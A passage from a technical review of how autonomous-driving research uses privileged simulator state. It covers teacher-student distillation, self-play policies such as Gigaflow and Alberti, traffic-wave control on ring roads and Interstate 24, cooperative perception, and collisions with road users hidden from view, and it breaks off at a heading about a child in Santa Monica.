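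They say their planner's main limitation is that it gathers information poorly. As a partial remedy, they add a bonus for actions that reduce the entropy of the belief, a measure of its uncertainty. On RockSample, a standard puzzle in which a rover must find out which rocks are worth collecting, their planner scored 16.8 with the bonus, compared with 13.4 for an established POMDP solver. They have not reported testing the bonus on driving.

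In the lorry example, a 5% chance of a hidden car amounts to 0.29 bits of entropy, and creeping far enough to see would remove all of it. A bonus of more than about 1.75 points per bit would outweigh the 0.5-point penalty and get the vehicle moving. However, the engineer has to choose the size of the bonus, and it rewards any reduction in uncertainty, even when the new knowledge would not change what the vehicle does. The exact POMDP value needs no such setting, because it counts information as valuable only when it leads to a better action.

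## Simulated drivers trained on the simulator's true state

Bouton and colleagues' intersection policy needed the true state, or a belief about it, whenever it drove. Exact simulator data can also help train a policy that drives from cameras and never receives that data. Such a policy may learn behaviour that only makes sense for a driver who can see vehicles hidden behind lorries.

### Learning by Cheating

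In *Learning by cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) train a camera-based driving policy in two stages. They first train a teacher on privileged state, meaning true simulator data that a vehicle's own sensors could not supply. The teacher's input is an overhead map with separate layers for the road, lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. They then train a student to imitate the teacher using one forward-facing camera, the vehicle's speed and a command such as "turn left". Both networks output a short series of waypoints, which a simple controller converts into steering, throttle and braking.

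The teacher learned by copying about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot in the CARLA simulator. Chen and colleagues don't have the student copy the autopilot directly because a network learning from images has to learn to see and to drive at the same time, while the teacher is given the simulator's true state and only has to learn to drive. Unlike a recording, the trained teacher can produce waypoints for any situation, including ones the autopilot never got into. In the last phase of training, the student drives and the teacher supplies the waypoints it would have chosen at each moment, so if the student drifts towards the kerb, it gets an example of how to steer back. This procedure is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. From a single image, the teacher can also show what to do under every command, whether or not the route called for that turn.

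The student was the first to complete every route in the original CARLA benchmark, although that benchmark doesn't count collisions or red-light violations as failures. On the NoCrash benchmark, where a serious collision ends the attempt, the student's success rate in dense traffic was 18 percentage points above the previous best.

### Correct actions that the student can't explain

A map drawn from above shows a car behind a lorry as clearly as a car in the open. In the invented example from the previous section, a parked lorry has a 5% chance of hiding an approaching car. The teacher's map shows whether the car is there, so the teacher goes if the road is empty, for a value of 10, and waits if a car is coming, for a value of 5. The student receives the same image in both cases, but the correct answer is "go" 95% of the time and "wait" the other 5%.

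What the student learns from this depends on how its training measures error. Chen and colleagues minimise the absolute distance between the student's waypoints and the teacher's. When identical images come with different answers, the best single response under that measure is the median, which here is to go. Squared error would favour the mean, a slightly slower version of going. Other systems train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each action, and the best match is then an average over the possible states:

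$$\pi_S(a \mid o) = \sum_s P(s \mid o)\, \pi_T(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy, $\pi_S$ is the student's, and $P(s \mid o)$ is the probability of state $s$ given the student's observation $o$. A student that learned this policy perfectly would wait 5% of the time, whether or not a car was coming.

None of these students creeps forward to look. In the example, creeping is on average far better than going, but the teacher never creeps because it never needs to look. Creeping therefore has zero probability in every state on the right-hand side of the equation. More data of the same kind would not help, and neither would DAgger, which changes the situations the student gets labels for but still bases those labels on the true state.

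A student can sometimes learn something useful from a label whose cause isn't visible in its images. If hidden pedestrians are common beside stopped buses, the student may learn the sensible habit of slowing down beside buses. But it may equally learn to brake for something irrelevant that happened to be in the same images.

### LEAD and its less privileged teacher

By 2025, camera-based students in CARLA were still scoring well below their teachers, and most researchers were trying to fix this by improving the students. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, December 2025) changed the teacher instead. It distinguishes two ways in which a teacher has too much information. Visibility asymmetry means the teacher reacts to things the student's sensors do not show. Uncertainty asymmetry means the teacher has exact values for quantities the student can only estimate. For example, a teacher with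 exact speeds and accelerations can safely turn across oncoming traffic with very little room to spare, but a student that copies the manoeuvre from camera images may misjudge the gap.

They started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based teacher that predicts collisions from the exact outlines and motion of other road users and brakes when it finds one. They made six changes:

| Asymmetry | Behaviour of the new teacher |
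|---|---|
| Visibility | Ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking account of their size, the weather and the time of day |
| Visibility | Considers only traffic lights within the camera view |
| Visibility | Drives no faster than the typical flow of nearby traffic, even where the posted limit is higher, because the student sees speed signs only intermittently |
| Uncertainty | Brakes for visible hazards nearby, even without a predicted collision |
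| Uncertainty | Drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain |
| Uncertainty | Treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when turning across their path |

Nguyen and colleagues then trained two versions of TransFuser++, a student network that uses cameras and lidar, one on the original teacher's driving and the other on the new teacher's. The two datasets were the same size and covered the same places.

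The driving score in these tests is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by an infraction score. The infraction score starts at 1, and each infraction multiplies it by a penalty factor below 1. With a factor of 0.6, for example, a vehicle that finished its route would score 60 with one infraction and about 22 with three. Long routes offer more chances to commit infractions, so scores are much lower on Longest6 v2, with 36 routes of about 2 km, than on Bench2Drive, with 220 routes of about 150 m.

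| Teacher | Student, Longest6 v2 | Student, Bench2Drive | Teacher itself, Longest6 v2 | Teacher itself, Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 22.51 | 83.56 | 73 | 97.0 |
| LEAD | 34.05 | 84.94 | 73 | 96.8 |

On the long routes, the student's score rose by half, or 11.5 points. Each student score is an average over three training runs, with a reported spread of 4.42 points with the original teacher and 1.50 with the new one, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The student gained only 1.4 points on Bench2Drive, but it had less room to improve there.

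The new teacher and PDM-Lite had equal driving scores, which is the main evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' view that driving well and teaching well are different skills. But the two drove differently. On Longest6 v2, PDM-Lite completed all of the route distance and the new teacher only 93%, so the new teacher must have lost less of its score to infractions. On Bench2Drive, the new teacher finished 96.6% of routes without any infraction, compared with 92.3% for PDM-Lite. Part of the student's gain may therefore come from imitating a more careful driver, regardless of what the student could see.

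The comparison also tests all six changes together, so it can't show whether visibility or uncertainty mattered more, or whether one change produced most of the gain. Knowing this would be useful because some changes take more work than others. Filtering out road users that the student can't see could be automated for any simulator, but the extra braking and enlarged outlines need tuning by hand. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs this kind of tuning, and that it is unclear whether it would work with a learned teacher.

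The teacher's extra information is only one reason students fall behind. After Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network receives its route, scores rose to 42.13 and 89.29. More data, more sensors and a larger network raised them to 62 and 95.2. But in a town excluded from the training data, the best student had a driving score of 3.52, compared with 36.30 for PDM-Lite. The researchers attribute most of the remaining gap to pure imitation, in which small errors accumulate and the student has never learned to recover from them. They did not include a DAgger phase in the student's training.

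### Gigaflow's 3 million kilometres

A policy can also learn by trial and error among copies of itself, called self-play, instead of copying a teacher. The copies improve together, so the traffic around each one keeps changing and includes many near-misses that are rare in recordings of human driving. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained one network to control up to 150 road users at once in a simulator called Gigaflow. Each road user had its own settings for how much to value things like comfort or stopping at red lights, and could see only its own. The network drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

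The finished policy averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, which Sisask and colleagues describe as collisions and departures from the road. The incidents occurred during a long self-play run, in which the other drivers were copies of the same policy. The distance and time imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, so the result applies to slow city traffic among predictable drivers.

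Later papers often describe Gigaflow's policy as having privileged state. This is roughly right, since the policy had more information than sensors could give it, but it had less than the true state. According to Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, the policy receives the sizes, positions, headings and velocities of nearby road users, but not their accelerations, goals or driving styles. They also added noise to each vehicle's knowledge of its own state and to the way the state changes over time, and they describe the view of other road users and of the map as partial. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), who rebuilt the simulator's design, count exact speeds and road users hidden from view as privileged data in this kind of input.

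Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that the policy copes with real observation noise even though it was trained with minimal noise. They cite its performance on nuPlan and Waymax, two benchmarks built from recorded traffic in which software labelled the vehicles from real sensor data. In these scenes, traffic-light states may be wrong or missing, and obstacles can appear at the last moment. The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The researchers attributed nine of them to invalid starting positions or sensor noise, with other vehicles appearing inside the ego vehicle's outline. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

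These results set a record on both benchmarks, but they fall far short of 3 million km per incident. Each scene covers less than 100 m, so all the Waymax scenes together cover less than 4,410 km, or under 900 km for each avoidable at-fault collision. The comparison is rough, because the scenes include many difficult interactions and the other vehicles sometimes swerved straight into the ego vehicle. Still, the incident rate rose by a factor of thousands when the other drivers, the maps and the quality of the data all changed, and it is impossible to tell from these tests how much of the increase was due to perception.

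### The Tartu study

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu, where they hope to run the policy on a real car. Their better network scored 29 on CARLA's standard test routes, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. In Waymax, their network's collision rate was 2.20%, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow.

These low scores came mostly from problems with the rewards. At some red lights, for instance, the policy drove round the stop line through the oncoming lane, which the simulator did not penalise. Perfect observation does not explain the scores, since the CARLA tests also supplied exact data on other road users. However, the researchers regard the assumption of perfect observation as the more fundamental limitation, and it would remain even if the rewards were fixed.

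The policy's behaviour at stop signs may be an early example of the problem. In 62% of the 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, no other vehicle was present or the policy did not need to interact with any. Usually it stopped only when another vehicle was approaching. They attribute this to the lack of a reward for stopping at signs. But exact data also removes one reason to stop, because a policy that always has exact data on every car within 100 m gains nothing by pausing to look when a junction has a poor view. In a real car, it would drive through such junctions the same way.

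During training, Sisask and colleagues also varied the strength of each simulated car's steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including these changes in the policy's input. The resulting policies could drive in CARLA, where cars respond differently, while policies trained without the variation steered too much or too little and made no meaningful progress. The researchers have not yet varied the policy's observations in the same way, but they did leave each object's type out of its input because the real car's perception software can't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles.

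### Self-play from camera views

Yin and colleagues removed the exact data from the policy's input. Their simulator, Pictura, draws what each vehicle's cameras would see, and the policy learns from those pictures by self-play. The pictures are crude, with vehicles drawn as coloured boxes and a resolution of 96 × 54 pixels for each of the four cameras. But buildings and vehicles block the view as they would on a street. The policy, called Alberti, drove about 35 million km in training.

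They compared Alberti with two policies that received lists of numbers as input and had the same amount of training. One received the same inputs as Gigaflow, and the other did not receive other vehicles' speeds or the ego vehicle's exact position and angle in its lane.

| Test | Measure | Gigaflow's inputs | Reduced list | Camera views (Alberti) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA maps, medium traffic | At-fault collision rate | 0.043 | 0.037 | 0.060 |
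| | Off-road rate | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| | Red-light violation rate | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.058 |
| | Distance per infraction | 33.5 km | 27.0 km | 11.6 km |
| Layouts from Waymo recordings, full traffic | At-fault collision rate | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.006 |
| | Off-road rate | 0.067 | 0.143 | 0.014 |
| | Goals reached | 72% | 59% | 86% |

On the maps used in training, Alberti had more collisions than either of the other policies and ran far more red lights. Yin and colleagues suggest that traffic lights are hard to make out because they cover only a few pixels. Alberti was the best by a wide margin on road layouts from real recordings, which none of the policies had trained on.

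The reduced list contains less information than the full list but transferred worse, so having less information does not explain why the policy transferred better. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that a road in California and a road in CARLA look much alike when drawn as simple shapes, but have quite different distributions of lane spacings and speeds when written as numbers. The reduced list still includes vehicles hidden from view, so the table does not isolate the effect of occlusion.

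In the first column, a policy with the same kind of input as Gigaflow's, but far less training, went 33.5 km between infractions. This figure is not directly comparable with Gigaflow's because Yin and colleagues count red-light violations, but distance between incidents clearly depends a great deal on how a study sets up the test.

Two further experiments deal with occlusion directly. In the first, Yin and colleagues deleted one nearby road user from a scene and measured how much the policy's probability of braking changed, repeating this about 88,000 times. Deleting a completely hidden road user did not change Alberti's probability of braking, and could not have, because Alberti acts only on the current pictures, which are the same with or without a hidden car. The policy with Gigaflow's inputs still changed its braking for road users that no camera could have shown.

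In the second experiment, each policy took over a car approaching a blind corner with an oncoming vehicle hidden behind it. Over hundreds of trials, Alberti approached more slowly and was farther from the other vehicle when it came into view. Both policies then braked at similar rates, so Alberti's extra margin came from its caution before the other vehicle was visible. At similar corners with no vehicle behind them, Alberti was just as cautious, while the policy with exact data accelerated.

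Alberti learned to slow down at blind corners without being programmed to, because cars sometimes came out from behind them in training and arriving fast led to worse outcomes. A teacher with exact data can't demonstrate this behaviour. But the experiment measures speed and distance, not crashes. On the training maps, Alberti still collided more often overall than the policies with exact data, so its caution made up for only part of what it couldn't see. The pictures also contain none of the detection errors that real software makes, so Alberti has experienced occlusion but not a detector that misses a car in plain view.

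### Copying a self-play teacher into a camera policy

Although self-play can work from camera views, researchers still use privileged teachers, mainly to save computation. Training one network to copy another's trained policy in this way is called distillation. Rowe and colleagues compared the two approaches on a small image network and found that distillation reached the same score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than trial and error from images. Yin and colleagues could run the extra steps because Alberti is a small network that processes tiny images.

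Rowe and colleagues trained their teacher for 25 billion steps on exact data, and their student needed only 150 million. The student controls every vehicle during its training. At each moment, the program starts a copy of the simulation, lets the teacher drive in it, and uses the teacher's path as the student's target. The student then learns to interpret real photographs by training on pairs of matching real and simulated images. In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator reconstructed from real recordings, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for a network of the same design that had learned from human driving. But Rowe and colleagues list the teacher's extra information as a limitation, because the student may not be able to infer the teacher's action when something blocks the student's view.

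Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *TerraTransfer* for the assumption behind this approach, which is that the best action depends on the state of the scene, not on the kind of sensor used to perceive it. That holds if the sensor reveals the state. But a driver who can't see round a blind corner should act differently from one who can, so the sensor matters.

Their student keeps the teacher's decision-making layers unchanged and learns only to produce their inputs from a camera image. It trains on about 51 hours of recorded images, each paired with a description of the scene, and matches the teacher's action probabilities as in the averaging formula above. In HUGSIM, the student scored 0.490 and the teacher 0.520. Their scores were almost equal in the easy and medium scenes, but in the hard scenes the student scored 0.560 and the teacher 0.639. Xiong and colleagues take the small overall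 gap as a sign that most of the teacher's skill carried over. This is reasonable, but an average over 88 scenes doesn't show how the student behaves in the few where something important is out of sight. The comparison also doesn't test for the teacher's own weaknesses. The teacher learned in a world of plain boxes, so neither policy has learned to respond to brake lights or hand signals.

*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, describes a student that proposes several paths. During training, only the proposal closest to the teacher's path is corrected towards it, so the student can keep "go" and "wait" as separate options instead of blending them. A scoring network then chooses between the proposals, but it has only the same images to work from, and it can't choose to creep forward if the teacher never did. The student scored 95.3 on the NAVSIM benchmark, compared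 with 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. This isn't evidence that the system drives more safely than people, because NAVSIM scores only a four-second path and the scoring network was trained on similar targets.

Yin and colleagues expect distilled students to inherit their teachers' behaviour at blind corners unless the teachers' inputs are restricted too. LEAD's results suggest the same, although they come from a rule-based teacher. The blind-corner test has so far compared Alberti with a policy that has exact data, not with a distilled student, so the size of the inherited problem is unknown.

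### Exact data for the critic only

Exact data is harmful in a teacher because it determines which action the student copies, but training can also use it in other ways. Even Alberti depended on it indirectly, since the simulator used true positions to detect collisions. That does no harm, because real collisions also depend on where the cars actually are.

A less obvious option involves the critic. The self-play policies above all learned with two components. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. In the simplest version, the training program compares what happened with what the critic expected:

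$$\hat A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate and $r_t$ is the reward. The program makes the chosen action more likely the next time the actor has a similar observation if the advantage $\hat A_t$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The car needs only the actor, so the critic can use the true state $s_t$ while the actor uses only the observation $o_t$. This is called asymmetric actor-critic training.

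The lorry example shows how it differs from imitation. Suppose the actor currently goes half the time and creeps half the time. With an empty road, the critic expects the average of 10 and 8.5, which is 9.25. With a hidden car, it expects the average of −1000 and 4.5, which is −497.75. Subtracting these expectations from the actual results gives the advantages:

| Action | Road empty (95%) | Car hidden (5%) | Average |
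|---|---|---|---|
| Go | +0.75 | −502.25 | −24.4 |
| Creep forward | −0.75 | +502.25 | +24.4 |

In 95% of cases the road is empty and going is slightly better than creeping, so a student that copied a teacher would learn to go. The actor is trained on the combined consequences of its attempts, and the rare crash outweighs the many small gains, so it learns to creep. A critic that saw only the camera image would produce the same averages, but with about twice the variance in this example, because it could not anticipate which attempts would end in a crash. The actor would then need more attempts to learn to creep.

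Giving the true state only to the critic also avoids the error that leads QMDP to overrate waiting. The critic estimates the rewards that the actor will actually collect with its partial view. If the actor would wait behind the lorry forever, a well-trained critic gives waiting a value of zero.

One limit of the method is that the actor must try creeping by chance before it can learn that creeping helps. If the actor has a memory, its next action depends on that memory as well as on the state, so the critic's estimates may be wrong unless it has access to the memory too. A critic that needs the true state also can't be used outside the simulator. *DriveZero*'s teacher uses its critic while driving to compare a few possible actions, which raises its average nuPlan score from 93.01 to 93.57, but a camera-driven car could not do this with a critic that requires exact positions.

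Pictura does not test the idea, because Alberti's actor and critic share one network and the same camera images. A follow-up experiment could retrain Alberti with a critic that receives the exact state, then repeat the trials at blind corners. If the argument above is right, the policy should become just as cautious with less training.

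## Traffic control that relies on the state of every vehicle

A critic can use the true state because it works only inside the simulator. Some controllers would need such data on the road, because their goal concerns all the traffic, not just their own vehicle. On a crowded road, small differences in speed grow into stop-and-go waves, which travel backwards through the traffic and make each driver brake and then accelerate. An automated vehicle can damp these waves by driving more steadily than the people around it. According to Di and Shi's survey, transport engineers typically design controllers for automated vehicles that use rich, global information, but model human drivers as using only local information. Whether good control needs global information is a separate question from whether radio communication could supply it.

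### One automated car on a ring road

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (Stern, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a single-lane circular track 260 m around. The researchers told the drivers to close any gap that opened ahead. Stop-and-go waves formed within one to three minutes, without any obstacle or lane change. The researchers then changed how one car drove.

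The experiments tested two automatic controllers. Both measure the car's own speed and the gap to the car ahead, and work out the speed of the car ahead from these. FollowerStopper holds a target speed chosen by people watching the ring when the gap is long enough, and slows towards the speed of the car ahead when it isn't. The other, a proportional-integral (PI) controller, sets its own target by averaging the car's speed over the past 38 seconds, or about one lap, and adds up to 1 m/s if a large gap has opened. In a third run, a trained human driver tried to hold a target speed given by an observer.

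| Controller | Source of the target speed | Spread of speeds | Fuel use | Hard braking | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowerStopper | Outside observers | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver | Outside observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
| PI controller | The car's own past speed | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

In these runs, the only outside information the car received was a target speed, not the state of every vehicle, and that speed had to be accurate. With a target of 7.5 m/s, FollowerStopper matched the average speed of the traffic almost exactly, but 8 m/s was too fast for the traffic and the wave came back.

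Stern and colleagues attribute the PI controller's weaker result to its reliance on local information. That may be right for throughput, which rose in both runs with a target speed supplied from outside and fell slightly in the run without one. The other differences are harder to interpret because FollowerStopper's figures come from its best 55 seconds, after several adjustments to the target, while the PI controller's cover the whole 195 seconds it was active, including the time it took to calm the first wave. Each method was also tested only once, and the PI run had an extra car.

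### Why three numbers are enough in a simulated ring

*Flow* repeats the experiment in simulation with a learned policy that receives only the car's own speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's relative speed. The learned policies came close to the best steady speed at every density tested, including densities outside the training range. One of them had no memory and only two layers of three units each. With 22 cars on a 260 m ring, the best steady speed is 4.82 m/s, while FollowerStopper reached 4.15 m/s, the highest fixed target at which it could still remove the waves.

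The intelligent driver model, which controls the other 21 cars, explains why so little information is enough. When everyone drives at the same constant speed, acceleration and relative speed are zero, and the formula reduces to

$$g = \frac{g_0 + Tv}{\sqrt{1 - (v/v_0)^4}}$$

At low speeds the square root is almost 1, so $v \approx (g - g_0)/T$. The 22 cars are each 5 m long, which leaves 150 m of empty road, or 6.82 m per car. With *Flow*'s values of $g_0$ = 2 m and $T$ = 1 s, the steady speed is 4.82 m/s. The gap ahead therefore gives the policy most of the information it needs about the whole ring, if all the drivers follow the same formula and the policy has learned it.

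A ring also helps a local controller in ways that a highway doesn't. Cars can't overtake, so over a long enough period they all have the same average speed, and the PI controller can estimate the speed of the whole ring from its own car's speed. The traffic behind the automated car is also the traffic ahead of it, so any wave the car fails to calm soon reaches it again. On an open road, a car that responds only to vehicles ahead gets no such feedback. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) therefore proposes that connected vehicles also respond to the vehicles behind them.

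A direct comparison would train one policy on the full state and another on local data, then test both on the same ring. *Flow* reports only part of this comparison. Training with full observations took about 24 hours instead of 6, possibly because the larger input needed a larger network, and *Flow* didn't pursue this approach because the local policy was already near the optimum. A later experiment in the paper did use every car's position and speed, with several automated cars on a 230 m ring. The average speed settled at 3.70 m/s with three automated cars and 4.44 m/s with eleven, because the automated cars learned to follow one another closely. That experiment had no local version, so the value of the extra data is unknown. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* later used local observations in six simulated traffic systems and typically improved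 on human driving by 15–60%, although it assumed ideal communication between vehicles.

### The test on Interstate 24

In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium put 100 automated vehicles into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test for the CIRCLES consortium* (Ameli, Work and colleagues, 2024) presents the test as a way to find out whether the ring-road results carry over to a real highway. The consortium expected its vehicles to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

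*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes the control system's two layers. A central speed planner combined traffic data from outside companies with reports from the test vehicles and sent each vehicle a target speed over the mobile phone network. A controller in each vehicle then adjusted the vehicle's speed using the sensors the manufacturer had installed for adaptive cruise control. The controller could read all of the sensor data on some models but only part of it on others.

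The outside data described in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) were coarse. The company INRIX supplied average speeds for highway segments that averaged half a mile in length, and updated them about once a minute with a three-minute delay. Stop-and-go waves typically move backwards at around 15 km/h, so a wave travels about 750 m in three minutes, nearly the length of a segment. Data like these can show congestion ahead but not the current position of the next wave.

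Their learned controller, designed for the same highway, receives the car's speed, the leader's speed, the gap between them, and target speeds for the car's present position and for points 200 m, 500 m and 1 km ahead. The planner produces these targets by smoothing the INRIX data. A separate rule makes the car brake as hard as it is allowed to whenever the estimated time to collision with the leader is six seconds or less, so safety doesn't depend on the targets. In training, the reward included the fuel used by the 24 simulated cars behind, which the controller can't observe. The critic also received extra data that existed only in the simulator.

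With 4% of vehicles automated, the controller cut fuel use by more than 15% in simulated traffic with many waves. Lichtlé and colleagues report that it still smoothed traffic without the downstream data and, to a lesser extent, when other cars could change lanes. This is evidence that traffic control does not need a global view, but it comes from a one-lane simulation in which the leading car replays a recording.

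The best road measurement covers only one of the 100 vehicles. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) used roadside cameras to reconstruct the path of every car around it. The variance of speed was 50% lower over the 1.4 km behind the vehicle than in front of it. The effect was strongest at 200–400 m, and oscillations reappeared at about 600 m. The effect therefore extended beyond the scale of the earlier ring experiment, where the track was only 260 m around. But this was one vehicle on one morning, and some of the difference could be chance. For the fleet, brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled vehicles. That figure deserves less weight because the summary doesn't explain what comparison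 it is based on.

Hayat and colleagues' controller can work without downstream data. In its local mode, it bases the target speed on the leader's average speed over roughly one wave period. However, it can't work without the leader. Its highest safe speed is

$$v_{\text{safe}} = \sqrt{2\,|a_{\min}|\left(h - s_0 + \frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2\,|a_{l,\min}|}\right)}$$

where $h$ is the measured gap, $s_0$ is a safety distance, and $a_{\min}$ and $a_{l,\min}$ are the hardest braking of the automated car and the leader. Suppose both can brake at 6 m/s², $s_0$ is 5 m, and the leader is 20 m ahead at 10 m/s. The safe speed is then 16.7 m/s. If the radar loses the leader and the software assumes a gap of 100 m, the safe speed jumps to 35.2 m/s. Hayat and colleagues encountered lost signals several times during the test and list hills, curves, faults and limited radar range as possible causes. For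 this controller, losing sight of the nearest car is much more dangerous than having no data on traffic a kilometre away.

### How much a wider view adds

*Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* (2020) simulates traffic controllers with different amounts of information. A controller given the traffic density along the whole road removes close to 80% of the delay. One that uses connected vehicles about 500 m apart as sensors removes around 72%, and it approaches the full-information result as the spacing shrinks. Most of the benefit is therefore available without the state of every vehicle. However, both controllers receive data from along the road, so the comparison doesn't show how a car with only its own sensors would do.

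Complete information also has limited value because speed control can't relieve some congestion. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) reconstructs the traffic on a 5.6 km stretch of Interstate 24 and calculates, in hindsight, how much delay the best possible speed limits could have removed. The result was 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours, or 58.5%. A small fleet of automated vehicles working from live data would probably remove less delay than speed limits that everyone obeys.

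Data from other vehicles can considerably reduce the fuel a single vehicle uses. *Energy and Flow Effects of Optimal Automated Driving in Mixed Traffic* (2020) reports closed-loop tests in which a real car responds to simulated traffic. In the tests with a petrol Mazda, the car used 12% less fuel with an optimising controller without communication than with a standard model of a human driver, and 23% less with the connected version of the controller. The connected car also followed more closely, with an average time gap of 2.75 seconds instead of 3.32, so it didn't save fuel by leaving more space ahead.

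A controller can therefore substantially reduce stop-and-go waves without knowing the state of every vehicle. A wider view helps it choose the right average speed and prepare for slow traffic before the vehicle ahead reacts, but a few well-placed reports may serve those purposes nearly as well as data on every vehicle.

### Cooperative perception

In cooperative perception, vehicles or roadside units share what they detect by radio. Liu, in *Situation-aware Autonomous Driving Decision Making with Cooperative Perception on Demand*, writes the result as

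$$\mathbf{Z}^{[i]} = Z^{[i]} \cup \bigcup_{j} \left(Z^{[j]} \otimes Q^{[j,i]}\right)$$

Here $Z^{[i]}$ is what vehicle $i$ detects with its own sensors, $Z^{[j]}$ is what neighbour $j$ detects, and $Q^{[j,i]}$ is the neighbour's position and heading relative to vehicle $i$. The operator $\otimes$ shifts and rotates the neighbour's detections into vehicle $i$'s own coordinates, and the union merges the maps.

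In Liu's example, the ego vehicle is merging behind another car that blocks its view of approaching traffic. The ego vehicle, using only its own sensors, predicts that the leader will merge at its present speed. If the leader shares its detections, they include the approaching car, and the ego vehicle can predict that the leader will brake. Sharing detections also solves the problem of the van and the hidden slow car, as long as the van has a transmitter.

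Because radio capacity is limited, Liu's POMDP treats requesting the leader's data as an action that carries a penalty. The vehicle requests the data only when the leader's intention is unclear or the risk of a collision is high. A QMDP planner would never do so, because it would account for the penalty but not for the benefit of the information. The study's claim of safe and efficient driving depends on the assumptions that messages arrive without delay and that the shared data come with a correct estimate of their uncertainty.

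### Late, missing and false messages

Even a perfect radio link can transmit only what an equipped vehicle or roadside unit has detected. If 10% of vehicles are equipped and three vehicles can see into a hidden area, the chance that at least one of them can report on it is about 27%. At a quiet junction, there may be no other vehicle with a view of the hidden area.

A message is also out of date by the time it arrives. If it includes the time of measurement and the car's speed, the receiver can correct for most of the car's movement since then. If the car starts braking at 6 m/s² just after the measurement, the corrected position will be wrong by only 0.27 m after 0.3 seconds. This correction is of little use for traffic data that are three minutes old, because drivers have had time to change speed many times.

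Errors in $Q^{[j,i]}$ affect everything the neighbour reports. If a car is 50 m from the sender, a heading error of 2 degrees shifts its reported position sideways by about 1.7 m, roughly half a lane. If the ego vehicle also detects that car, the merged map may show it twice.

Lost messages are dangerous when the receiver assumes that no message means no vehicle. *Numerical Investigation of Traffic State Reconstruction and Control Using Connected Automated Vehicles* simulates a case in which four connected vehicles reach a traffic wave before the vehicle meant to dissipate it, but transmit nothing. The controller underestimates the width of the wave and fails to remove it completely. A shared list of vehicles should therefore include the area the sender could see, so the receiver can tell empty space from unobserved space.

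Suppose a roadside unit can see behind the parked lorry, where there is a 5% chance of a hidden car. Its detector finds a real car 90% of the time and, when there is no car, wrongly reports one 5% of the time. If its errors are independent, one "empty" report reduces the probability of a car to 0.55%, and a second reduces it to 0.06%. Going becomes the best action below 0.1%, so two false "empty" reports are enough to make a vehicle go when a car is there.

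Suppose that 2% of units always report "empty" because of a fault or tampering. Two reports from the same unit then leave the probability at 0.17%, and further reports never bring it below about 0.13%, since a compromised unit would keep sending the same report. One report each from two independent units reduces it to 0.08%. An attacker who can pose as several senders defeats this check, and a digital signature proves who sent a message but doesn't prove that its contents are true.

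Conversely, a false report of a car would raise the probability from 5% to nearly 50% and keep the vehicle waiting at an empty junction. An attacker would have to deceive the vehicle's detector to cause either error through its own sensors, but a false message directly adds the car to the list or marks the space behind the lorry as clear.

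## Road users hidden from view

If no other vehicle can report what is behind a lorry, an automated vehicle has to set its speed without that information. Driverless cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have at least four times hit road users who came out of such hidden areas.

### Three collisions at intersections

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) summarises three of these collisions from reports filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In the first, reported in October 2023, a Waymo vehicle collided with a passenger car that a city bus had hidden from it at an intersection in San Francisco. In February 2024, also at a San Francisco intersection, a Waymo vehicle struck a cyclist who had been behind a delivery truck. In the third, reported in April 2024, an SUV had stopped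 before an intersection in Phoenix, in the lane beside the Waymo vehicle, and blocked its view of a car turning left across its path.

The reports mention only minor injuries and assign no blame. The summary gives no speeds, distances or timings, so readers cannot calculate whether a slower approach would have prevented any of the three.

Nyberg and colleagues infer that the situations were hard for people too, since the human drivers didn't avoid the collisions either. I would not put much weight on this, because a near miss produces no collision report, so the records leave out every case in which someone reacted in time. Blocked views also affect companies other than Waymo. Apple's 2023 report to the California authorities lists 11 occasions when an obstructed sensor view forced the safety driver of a test vehicle to take over.

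### The child in Santa Monica

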